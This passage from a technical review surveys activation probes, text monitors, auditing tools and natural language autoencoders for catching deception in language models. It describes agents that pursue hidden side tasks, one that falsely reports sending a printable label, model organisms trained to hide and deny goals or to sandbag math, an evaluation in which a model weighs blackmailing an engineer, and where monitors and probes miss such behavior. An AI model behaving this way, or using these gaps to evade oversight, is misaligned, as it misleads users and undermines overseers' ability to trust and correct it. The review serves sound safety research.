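Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested how much the method improves with more data and larger probes. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Most start from an existing conversation and add a question about it. Suppose a model has summarized a lamp's features and the user asks, "Did you respond truthfully just now?" The reply "Yes, I was being straight with you" is honest if the summary was accurate and false if the model had changed the wattage.

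In FIBS, 39,250 replies consist of fixed text like this that can be true or false depending on what came before. A probe can't label them by their wording and has to use the rest of the conversation. Other families come from social deception games such as Werewolf, from conversations in which a user pressures the model to give up a correct answer, and from assistants that misreport the result of a database search.

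The researchers generated 455,899 transcripts and had four inexpensive language models judge more than 300,000 of them. They kept only the judged transcripts whose labels all four models agreed with. They then removed more transcripts so that exactly half of those remaining contained falsehoods, and so that neither the length of the reply nor the number of messages predicted the label. If lies had tended to be longer, a probe could have scored well by measuring length.

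An estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong. This figure comes from comparing samples of the labels with the verdicts of a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, so it measures disagreement with Fable and does not count mistakes that all the judges share. UBfuzz, the sanitizer-testing tool, has the same limitation when every compiler misses a fault.

A bigger concern may be that Gemma 3 27B and a modified version of it produced 47% of the final replies, often under a hidden instruction to deceive that the researchers then removed from the transcript. A probe for another model therefore learns mostly from that model's activations as it reads falsehoods it didn't write. Only tests can show whether the same pattern appears when the model itself lies. Only 5.5% of the transcripts include the step-by-step reasoning that current models usually write before they answer.

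### Reading many layers and tokens

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four designs of probe. All of them use six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. These are the sizes for Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters and 4,096 activations per token in each layer:

| Probe | Tokens it reads | Numbers learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The last one | 24,582 |
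| Small neural network | The last one | 6,294,534 |
| Covariance | All of the last question and reply | 3,178,881 |
| Axial | All of the last question and reply | 7,347,969 |

The linear version consists of six probes, one per layer, each with 4,096 weights and a constant. The result is the average of their outputs. The small neural network works the same way but can also respond to combinations of activations, which a weighted sum can't.

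The covariance probe reduces the activations at each token to 64 numbers. It then measures each number's average over the text and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. The axial probe is a small transformer, the same general design as a language model. It repeatedly compares each token with the ones before it, and then the layers with one another. Even this probe is only about 0.002% the size of the model it reads.

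On transcripts held out of training, the axial probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 and the six linear probes averaged 0.925. These transcripts came from the same families as the training data, so this test was easier than one on a new kind of task would be.

The researchers also developed a way to use these probes on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. After each action, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supply the answer "No." and record the probe's output, then do the same with "Yes." and subtract the second output from the first. If the probe gives 0.9 for "No." and 0.2 for "Yes.", the difference is 0.7, which suggests that the denial is a lie. If some feature of the conversation raises the probe's output for both answers, it might give 0.9 and 0.85, and the difference of 0.05 would not raise an alarm. This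 method takes a little more compute because the model has to process the extra question and both answers.

### What deployed probes cost

Google DeepMind and Anthropic each described probes for commercial models in January 2026. Both sets of probes are meant to detect misuse by the user rather than lies by the model. This makes labeling easier, because a security expert can label a request as an attack without deciding what the model believes.

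*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's earlier defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The defense used one language model to check the user's input and another to check the model's output. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first replaced these two classifiers with a single one that reads the whole exchange. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to do most of the checking with less compute.

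A probe takes little computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, a linear probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small language model with four billion parameters takes about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic's probe has to score a response while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers a complete exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences before one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe's score toward 0.5 on those shared sentences. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score was highest, so low scores on a harmless opening added little to the training loss. They also averaged the scores over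 16 tokens at a time so that a single odd token wouldn't stop a response.

On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It did flag more harmless scientific requests. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so a combination of both was better than either alone. The final system uses the probe on all traffic and the Haiku classifier on the exchanges that the probe finds suspicious:

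| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier in the second row. The third system had already reduced compute by a factor of 5.4, partly through newer models and more efficient software, and the probe reduced it by a further factor of eight. The figures for the last system come from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last system refused slightly more requests than the third, but people paid to attack it found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four.

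### Why long inputs broke earlier probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to distinguish from harmless ones, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. The probes worked fairly well on short prompts, but Gemini accepts inputs up to about a million tokens long, and an attacker can hide a short request in a huge amount of code.

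Averaging the probe's scores over all tokens can miss a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose each token of a 30-token attack scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 60 tokens, the average is 4.5 and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so it doesn't. Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this problem, but among 900,000 harmless tokens, at least one will probably get a high score by accident.

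| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| The same, with long inputs in its training data | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Probe that uses the highest average over ten neighboring tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
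| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Training on long inputs also solves the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations don't fit in the training processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues chose the probe with the ten-token average, which needs only short training examples.

They set the probe's threshold by weighting mistakes differently. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security 2. Lowering the threshold to catch another 5% of attacks is therefore not worthwhile if it also flags another 1% of ordinary traffic, since 5 × 5 is less than 1 × 50. Someone more worried about attacks could change the weights and get a different threshold for the same probe.

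With these weights, the chosen probe had a total error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The gap was much larger for attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, of which the probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%. Google has since put misuse probes based on this work into Gemini.

### Passing doubtful cases to a slower model

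A probe that costs almost nothing to run can decide the clear cases and leave the rest to a more expensive language model. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if its score is above the higher one. It sends only the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. They also found that a combination could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

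Anthropic's system has only one threshold for sending a case to a larger model, the Haiku classifier, and its probe never refuses a request alone. If the probe's score is high enough, the classifier reads the exchange, and the final score is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the classifier's. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier. Out of a million requests, the classifier would read about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500.

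QMSan and CombiSan save time in much the same way, but their fast checks are deliberately oversensitive and so miss few faults. A probe can miss an attack by giving it a low score, and the attack then never reaches the slower model. Cunningham and colleagues could set the first threshold low because a false alarm at that stage leads only to some extra computing, not a refusal.

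## How often probes miss misbehavior or raise false alarms

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it doesn't require a threshold. But a monitor in use needs a threshold, so a more useful number for it is recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of bad cases the probe catches when its threshold flags only a stated share of good cases.

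A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch few lies at a low false-positive rate. As an invented example, suppose we test a probe on 100 lies and 100 honest responses, and every lie scores higher than 97 of the honest responses but lower than the other three. The AUROC is 0.97. The probe catches every lie if we accept three false alarms, but none if we accept only two. The three high-scoring honest responses have little effect on the AUROC because they account for only 3% of the pairs, but they prevent the probe from catching any lies when the false-positive rate must stay below 3%.

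### When bad cases are rare

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. In another example with invented numbers, an agent takes a million steps, 100 of them bad, and a probe with 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate monitors it.

| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 50 |
| Good | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,049 |

Only about one alarm in 200 is real. Catching all 100 bad steps would hardly change this, because the probe would still raise 9,999 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real at 50% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.005%.

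Whether false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If a larger language model checks each flagged step, as in the systems that Google DeepMind and Anthropic built, 10,049 checks per million steps take little compute. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 840 hours. AddressSanitizer largely avoids the problem because nearly every report from its basic checks is a real fault, however rare faults are.

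The share of bad cases also varies between models. *AgentDecept* tested nine models on everyday tasks while pressuring them to mislead the user. Among the runs it could classify, an AI judge found deception in 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. The same probe and threshold could therefore give mostly real alarms on one model and only false alarms on another.

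### High AUROC, low recall

The agents in these tests worked with simulated email, shopping and music apps, averaging 16 turns per run. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. This run received a higher task-completion score than a run in which another agent admitted the problem.

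To detect explicit false claims like this one, the researchers trained a linear probe. On runs by Gemini models, it reached an AUROC of 0.979, but its recall depended heavily on the threshold:

| Neutral turns flagged | Bad runs caught, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) |

These figures are imprecise because there were only 37 bad runs. The true recall at the 2% setting could plausibly be between about 41% and 71%.

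The table also counts recall per run but false positives per turn, so we can't treat the 2% false positive rate as the share of honest runs that someone would have to review. An honest run can set off a false alarm at any turn. If false alarms were independent, the 2% setting would flag about 28% of honest runs with 16 turns. The real share is probably much lower, since so many false alarms would be hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.979.

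The researchers replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations, not on those of the agents that made the false claims. Their result shows that a model's activations can indicate that something is wrong with a false report it is reading. That is useful for monitoring, but it's closer to having a second model review the text than to reading the internal state of the agent that wrote it.

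### Probes against text monitors

Hollinsworth and colleagues did read the agent's own activations, using probes they had trained on the FIBS dataset. They tested the probes on two agent benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In both, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, and in some runs the agent also has a side task the user did not request. Every step from the start of the side task onwards counts as bad. For comparison, the researchers had language models read the agent's messages and actions, but not its reasoning, and rate how suspicious each step was from 0 to 100.

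The headline AUROCs for SHADE-Arena are 98.7% for a probe and 97.7% for the best of these text monitors. For BashArena, the headline figures come from one agent, Qwen3.5-397B, and are 98.0% and 97.6%. The differences look negligible, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate shows a much larger gap. These are the BashArena results for the covariance probe and for a monitor based on Claude Haiku 5.5:

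| Agent | Text monitor: AUROC | Text monitor: recall | Probe: AUROC | Probe: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976 | 35% | 0.980 | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967 | 51% | 0.972 | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.967 | 48% | 0.991 | 92% |

So AUROC can hide a probe's strengths as well as its weaknesses. In the first row, the probe catches twice as many bad steps, though its AUROC is almost the same.

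Some text monitors couldn't operate at a 1% false-positive rate. GPT-6.1 Sol often gave the maximum score of 100, and 4.6% to 11.9% of the good steps on BashArena received that score, counting requests that its provider blocked. Even the strictest threshold would flag all of these steps, so recall at that false-positive rate was zero, although the AUROC was above 0.92. Nemotron-3 Ultra had the same problem when it monitored its own runs, giving the top score to 1.03% of the good steps.

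For several reasons, these results don't show that probes are generally better than text monitors. Safety filters interfered with the commercial models. On one agent's SHADE-Arena runs, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to rate about half of the bad steps and about 5% of the good ones. The researchers treated each refusal as maximum suspicion, which is reasonable but doesn't show how well Opus would have judged the text. Kimi K3's conversation format also keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in the model's input, where it can affect the activations the probe reads, but the text monitors weren't given that reasoning. This may have helped the Kimi K3 probe, though keeping the reasoning made almost no difference for Nemotron-3 Ultra on SHADE-Arena.

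The probes didn't always do better, either. On Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena runs, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the bad steps at a false-positive rate just under 1%, and the best probe, the covariance probe, caught 64.5%. The best probe design also varied by agent. The linear probe caught 16.4% for Kimi K3, but for Nemotron-3 Ultra it caught 45.6%, compared with 29.1% for the covariance probe. Someone monitoring a new model would need test cases from that model to know which probe to use.

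The question that the researchers add after each step also affects how well the probe works. On BashArena, they asked "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" because a more general question led to false positives in the long runs. The specific question raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on Qwen3.5-397B. A developer who doesn't know what kind of misbehavior to expect can't tailor the question this way.

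### Setting the threshold in advance

For the recall figures on the two benchmarks, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the test data to set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of the good steps. This doesn't affect the AUROCs, but it makes the recall figures optimistic, because a monitor in use needs a threshold before anyone has labeled its data.

They also ran some tests with thresholds set in advance. In one, a hint led a model to abandon the answer it otherwise always gave to a multiple-choice question. The researchers chose a threshold that flagged 5% of honest FIBS transcripts and applied it unchanged to this test. On most of the larger models, the axial probe, their largest design, caught 53% to 97% of the false answers and flagged at most 7% of the honest ones. On the two smallest models, the axial and covariance probes flagged 20% to 97% of the honest answers, well above the intended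 5%.

The method worked better on politically sensitive questions, which models developed in China often answer falsely. On four Qwen models with at least nine billion parameters, the axial probe caught 86% to 100% of the false answers and flagged at most 4% of the honest ones. The test used only answers that an AI judge rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. Ordinary conversations include many borderline answers, which are probably harder to classify.

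A mistake in setting a probe's threshold can considerably change its reported recall. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) repeated Apollo Research's 2025 experiments with linear probes and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. The original result was a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Correcting the code lowered recall to 73.2%.

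### Models trained to hide something

Testing a lie detector requires lies that the testers know about. Just as UBfuzz plants a fault in a valid program, researchers can train a known hidden behavior into a model, which is then called a model organism. But the model's false statement is a lie only if the model believes the opposite.

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One earlier organism had been trained to treat the user as a woman, but in 23% of new situations it assumed the user was a man.

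They therefore trained 13 new models, covering seven hidden behaviors. One of these models assumes the user is a woman. When the user asks it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it chooses the feminine forms. When the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it replies that it has no information about their gender, although it writes in its reasoning that it knows. The researchers kept only lies where a model's reasoning showed the hidden belief.

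The researchers compared four detectors on these organisms and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The first is a probe that follows Apollo's design. The second is a probe the researchers developed, called Did-You-Lie, which reads the model's activations where it answers yes or no to a question such as "did you lie in the last message?" The third uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, and the fourth is a language model that reads the tested model's reasoning. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

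| Detector | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Prompted lies: AUROC | Organisms: balanced accuracy | Organisms: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Language model reading the reasoning | – | – | 0.82 | – |

The two probes have the same AUROC on the organisms but different balanced accuracies. Each probe's threshold flagged 1% of ordinary responses. If that rate also held for the organisms' honest answers, the Apollo-style probe caught roughly 5% of the lies and the Did-You-Lie probe roughly 31%.

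The result for the language model is less impressive than it looks, because the test included only lies that the reasoning revealed.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether the drop came from the training or from the type of lie by prompting ordinary models to behave like the gender organisms. The Did-You-Lie probe still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, so its drop seems to come from the training. The Apollo-style probe did little better than chance even on these models, so it apparently doesn't detect this kind of lie.

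### Why two studies of the same models disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues say these earlier results show that probes were "ineffective", which is a little too strong given what the Did-You-Lie probe could still detect. They tested their own axial probe on seven of the same organisms and an eighth they had trained. The probe had to distinguish an organism's denials of its real goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have, without access to the organism's reasoning.

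| Behavior that the model denies | AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fictional cloud company to some customers | 0.997 | 94% |
| Steers users away from requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% |
| Praises the work of apparent Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 37% |
| Presents itself as better than other AI systems | 0.90 | 17% |
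| Assumes that the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
| Deliberately fails math questions in English | 0.63 | 5% |

Median recall was only 40%, even though five of the eight AUROCs were between 90.4% and 99.7% and each organism had its own threshold, set on its honest answers. The organisms also rank differently by recall than by AUROC. The probe caught 48% of the lies about the user being a woman but only 17% of those about self-promotion, although its AUROC was higher for self-promotion.

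On the seven shared organisms, with similar questions as controls, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Part of this gap comes from the design, because the Did-You-Lie probe reads only one layer at one token and the axial probe reads much more. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tried linear probes on single layers, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across layers, so the design explains about half of the gap even with the best layer. The rest could come from the much larger training set or from other differences between the studies, and nobody has separated these effects. In this comparison the axial probe also had access to the organism's reasoning, where its goal is written out.

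The two groups also have different standards. Cooney and colleagues mainly ask whether a detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with at least 95% confidence. A probe that misses more than half of the lies can't, so the newer results don't overturn their conclusion. Cooney and colleagues find it more plausible that probes could be one of several tools in an audit, and the newer results strengthen that case.

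Even there, a probe may add little to a simpler method. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. This method had a median recall of 39% and a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

### A denial that may be sincere

The organism in the first row of the table, bird-labs, was trained to steer users who ask about graphics processors toward renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, but only if the system prompt says they are enterprise customers. If it says they are on the free tier, the model behaves as it did before this training. In held-out tests, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 enterprise conversations and none of 159 free-tier ones. It denied having the goal to both kinds of user.

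On the enterprise tier, the probe caught 94% of the denials at a 2% false-positive rate. On the free tier, it caught 2% of the denials, and the AUROC fell from 99.7% to 75%. The model denies the same goal on both tiers and only one line of the system prompt changes, so the wording of the denials can't explain the difference.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, and that this persona doesn't believe it has a hidden goal. During training, they had kept the model's free-tier behavior close to the original model's. If they are right, the free-tier denial isn't knowingly false, and the probe is correct not to flag it.

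For an auditor, though, it's still a miss. An auditor who tested only the free tier would get honest-looking scores from a model that promotes Bird Labs to every enterprise customer. A sanitizer likewise reports a fault only in a run where the fault happens, but a programmer can measure which lines of code the tests have reached. We have no comparable list of a model's personas, so an auditor wouldn't know which line of the prompt to change.

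The researchers offer a similar explanation for the organism that fails math questions, where the probe caught only 5% of the lies. When they put an example of the behavior earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this as a sign that the model may not have believed in its hidden goal without a reminder. A second method, in which a language model answers questions about another model's activations, also performed worst on this organism.

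This explanation is less convincing than the one for bird-labs. The test included only denials where the organism's reasoning mentioned the hidden behavior, in words such as "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English". The added example also puts a deliberately wrong answer into the conversation, which may have given the probe something easier to detect. If we explain a miss by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying, we need evidence of what it believed that doesn't come from the probe, because otherwise no miss could count against the probe.

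### One probe for every kind of lie

Lies to please the user, lies under pressure and attempts to hide a poor result may look different in a model's activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, using ten sets of deceptive and honest responses from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model. They trained linear probes on pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive, and varied the wording so that one pair might be about exaggeration and another about concealment.

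| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| General instructions about honesty and deception | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialized probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The benefit of specializing varied widely. In a game where the model had to convince someone of a lie, the general probe scored 0.984 and the best specialized one 0.985. On a set of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew, the general probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

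The last row of the table is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winner by looking at the test results, and with dozens of probes to choose from, some will do well by luck. Their experiments on artificial data suggest that specialized probes often help even when chosen in advance, if the user knows what kind of deception to expect. Probes trained on examples from the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain a usable signal, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often fails to detect it in another.

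In *AgentDecept*, combining probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording lowered the AUROC to 0.943 and recall at the 2% setting from 56.8% to 35.9%. But only two of the 39 bad runs there lacked a false claim, so the test provides very little evidence about how well probes detect concealment or evasive wording.

Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained one probe on 28 families of examples. Its performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as they added examples, up to the full training set. With the number of examples held fixed, adding families helped mainly when the training set was small. With 15,000 examples or more, it changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015. These results come from larger models and more flexible probes, so they don't contradict the finding on Gemma, but they suggest that some of the earlier failures came from small training sets and simple probes. The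 probe's uneven results on the eight organisms show that the problem remains.

### When the model changes

Developers often update a model after someone has built a probe for it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested whether probes still work after such updates. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, had little effect on most probes. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, often made probes unreliable. In most of these cases, the activations still contained the information, but no longer in the direction the probe reads.

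A probe that has stopped working in this way doesn't produce an error message. It may just raise fewer alarms, which could also mean that the model has become more honest. The researchers recommend retesting every probe after fine-tuning. They could sometimes repair a probe without new labels by realigning the activations. If that fails, they suggest retraining it with labeled examples.

The Did-You-Lie results show that retraining the probe may not be enough, since Cooney and colleagues trained a new one for every model organism and performance still dropped. More generally, training a model against a probe could spoil the probe, because the training may reward both honest answers and activations that avoid an alarm.

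Retraining can make a probe worse. In the game where a model should tell allies the truth and lie to rivals, Jayabahu compared 14 versions of the system prompt without changing the model. A probe trained once, on conversations with allies under another prompt, had AUROCs of 0.875 to 1.000 in conversations with rivals. When he retrained the probe for each prompt, again only on conversations with allies, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one prompt, the old probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080. Both had classified every test conversation with an ally correctly, so testing only on those honest conversations would not have revealed the new probe's failure.

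## Using internal monitors to look for unknown misbehavior

A probe is built to detect a kind of fault its builders had in mind. The lie-detecting probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested could often flag a model's false denial of a goal, but someone first had to ask the model about that goal. An auditor who receives a new model often doesn't know what to ask. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions that an auditor would ideally be able to ask an AI assistant, such as whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to and whether it treats users differently after inferring something about their identity.

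Some internal tools give more open-ended answers than a probe. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, which researchers label by looking at the text that activates each one. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words without needing a question.

| Tool | What the auditor receives | What the auditor still has to confirm |
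|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for a response or a token | That the response contains the fault |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of labeled features and the tokens that activate them | That the model behaves unusually on those topics |
| Activation oracle | A sentence that answers the auditor's question | That the answer is true and not just a plausible guess |
| NLA | A few short passages about one token | Which of the claims are true, and whether they affect what the model does |

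An AddressSanitizer report points to an actual fault, but these tools give the auditor something closer to a lead.

### Auditing models with planted behaviors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much such leads help. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or favoring a particular country. They trained in each behavior with either example conversations or invented documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess to it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Before the training against confessing, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The more effective of the two methods reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

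An AI agent then audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With every set, it could talk to the model and change the model's system prompt. At the end of each audit it submitted up to ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them described the planted behavior. This measure is generous because a real auditor with ten guesses would still have to work out which one was right.

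The agent succeeded in about 37% of runs with conversation alone. The best tools raised this to more than 50% without using activations. They used a second language model to write varied prompts, ran the audited model on them and gave the agent the results.

One of these tools made the audited model write the user's side of a conversation. This worked well on a model that excessively praised the work of Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. Because its training conversations had involved these researchers, the model wrote user messages like "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". The agent sent these messages back to the model and saw the excessive praise in its replies.

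Activation oracles were the best of the internal tools. On the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they beat plain conversation for 8 of the 14 behaviors. The gain was especially large for opposition to AI regulation, which the agent found in 88% of runs with an oracle and in none without one. Steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations to push the model in some direction, helped with 6 behaviors. Sparse autoencoders and a simpler tool, the logit lens, helped less.

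The regulation model argued against oversight only when a conversation turned to AI policy, so an agent that never raised the subject saw no sign of this. In one audit, the agent got the subject from a sparse autoencoder, whose most active features across 50 generic prompts included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". The agent guessed that the model had unusual opinions about regulation, asked it about them and confirmed the guess. Internal tools may be most useful in cases like this, where the behavior is easy to recognize once someone brings up the right topic.

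Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained enough evidence to identify the behavior, without an agent in between. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. The agent might use a good tool only five to ten times before going back to conversation, follow a false lead, or see the planted behavior and dismiss it as incidental. The internal tools helped mainly with the easier models. Models were harder to audit if they had learned their behavior from conversations or had been trained more strongly not to confess it. A developer can't assume that a model with a real hidden behavior would resemble the easier ones.

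### Turning activations into text

The AuditBench tools did not include NLAs, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the audited model. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations `h` of one token at one layer and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations:

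```
text  = verbalizer(h)
h2    = reconstructor(text)
error = sum of the squared differences between h and h2
```

Training reduces the reconstruction error. The verbalizer writes descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from pairs of descriptions and activations. Nobody has to label what the activations mean, so the method doesn't require a list of faults.

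The researchers measure success by comparing the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance. The researchers reached 60% to 80%.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be processing at a given point in a text. They also tested the finished NLAs for a hidden code by rewording the descriptions, changing the order of their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning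 of the words.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. One test checked whether the model would blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he planned to replace it and was having an affair. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, the model didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model recognizes a test, its good behavior there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

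To find out how common this was, the researchers generated an NLA description for each of 50 random tokens from every response. A language model judged whether each description referred to an evaluation, and one positive judgment was enough to mark the whole transcript as aware. The model's judgments matched those of two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, a review of the model's text found no awareness. The text review found awareness in more than 5% of transcripts only in the blackmail test.

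Nobody can observe directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers looked for indirect confirmation in three ways:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | NLAs found less awareness in real use, for example in 2 of 50 coding sessions |
| Push the activations toward or away from awareness of a test | Measured awareness rose or fell as expected in all six evaluations |
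| Rewrite test questions to look more realistic | Measured awareness was equal or lower in all eleven evaluations |

For the third check, a multiple-choice chemistry question was rewritten as a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. Some differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

The second check is the weakest evidence of the three, because the NLA reads the same activations that the researchers altered. The result confirms that the NLA responds to that pattern, not that the unaltered model held the belief. In the other two checks, the NLA might partly be recognizing the format of a test. One description that counted as aware read "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a well-known programming benchmark. A model can recognize a familiar kind of question without concluding anything about who is watching.

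The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would be marked as aware, because each transcript has 50 descriptions. Both of the flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate of flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% means little.

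Sampling can also miss awareness of being tested. In the blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness than the text review did, apparently because the model mentioned the test in only a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If 1% of the tokens contained the evidence, a sample of 50 would miss all of it 61% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how often a model thinks it is being tested.

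Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would be simpler, but the question could prompt it to notice clues it had missed, and the answer is useful only if the model is honest.

### How the descriptions can be wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One description for a text about Korean historical records included a false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

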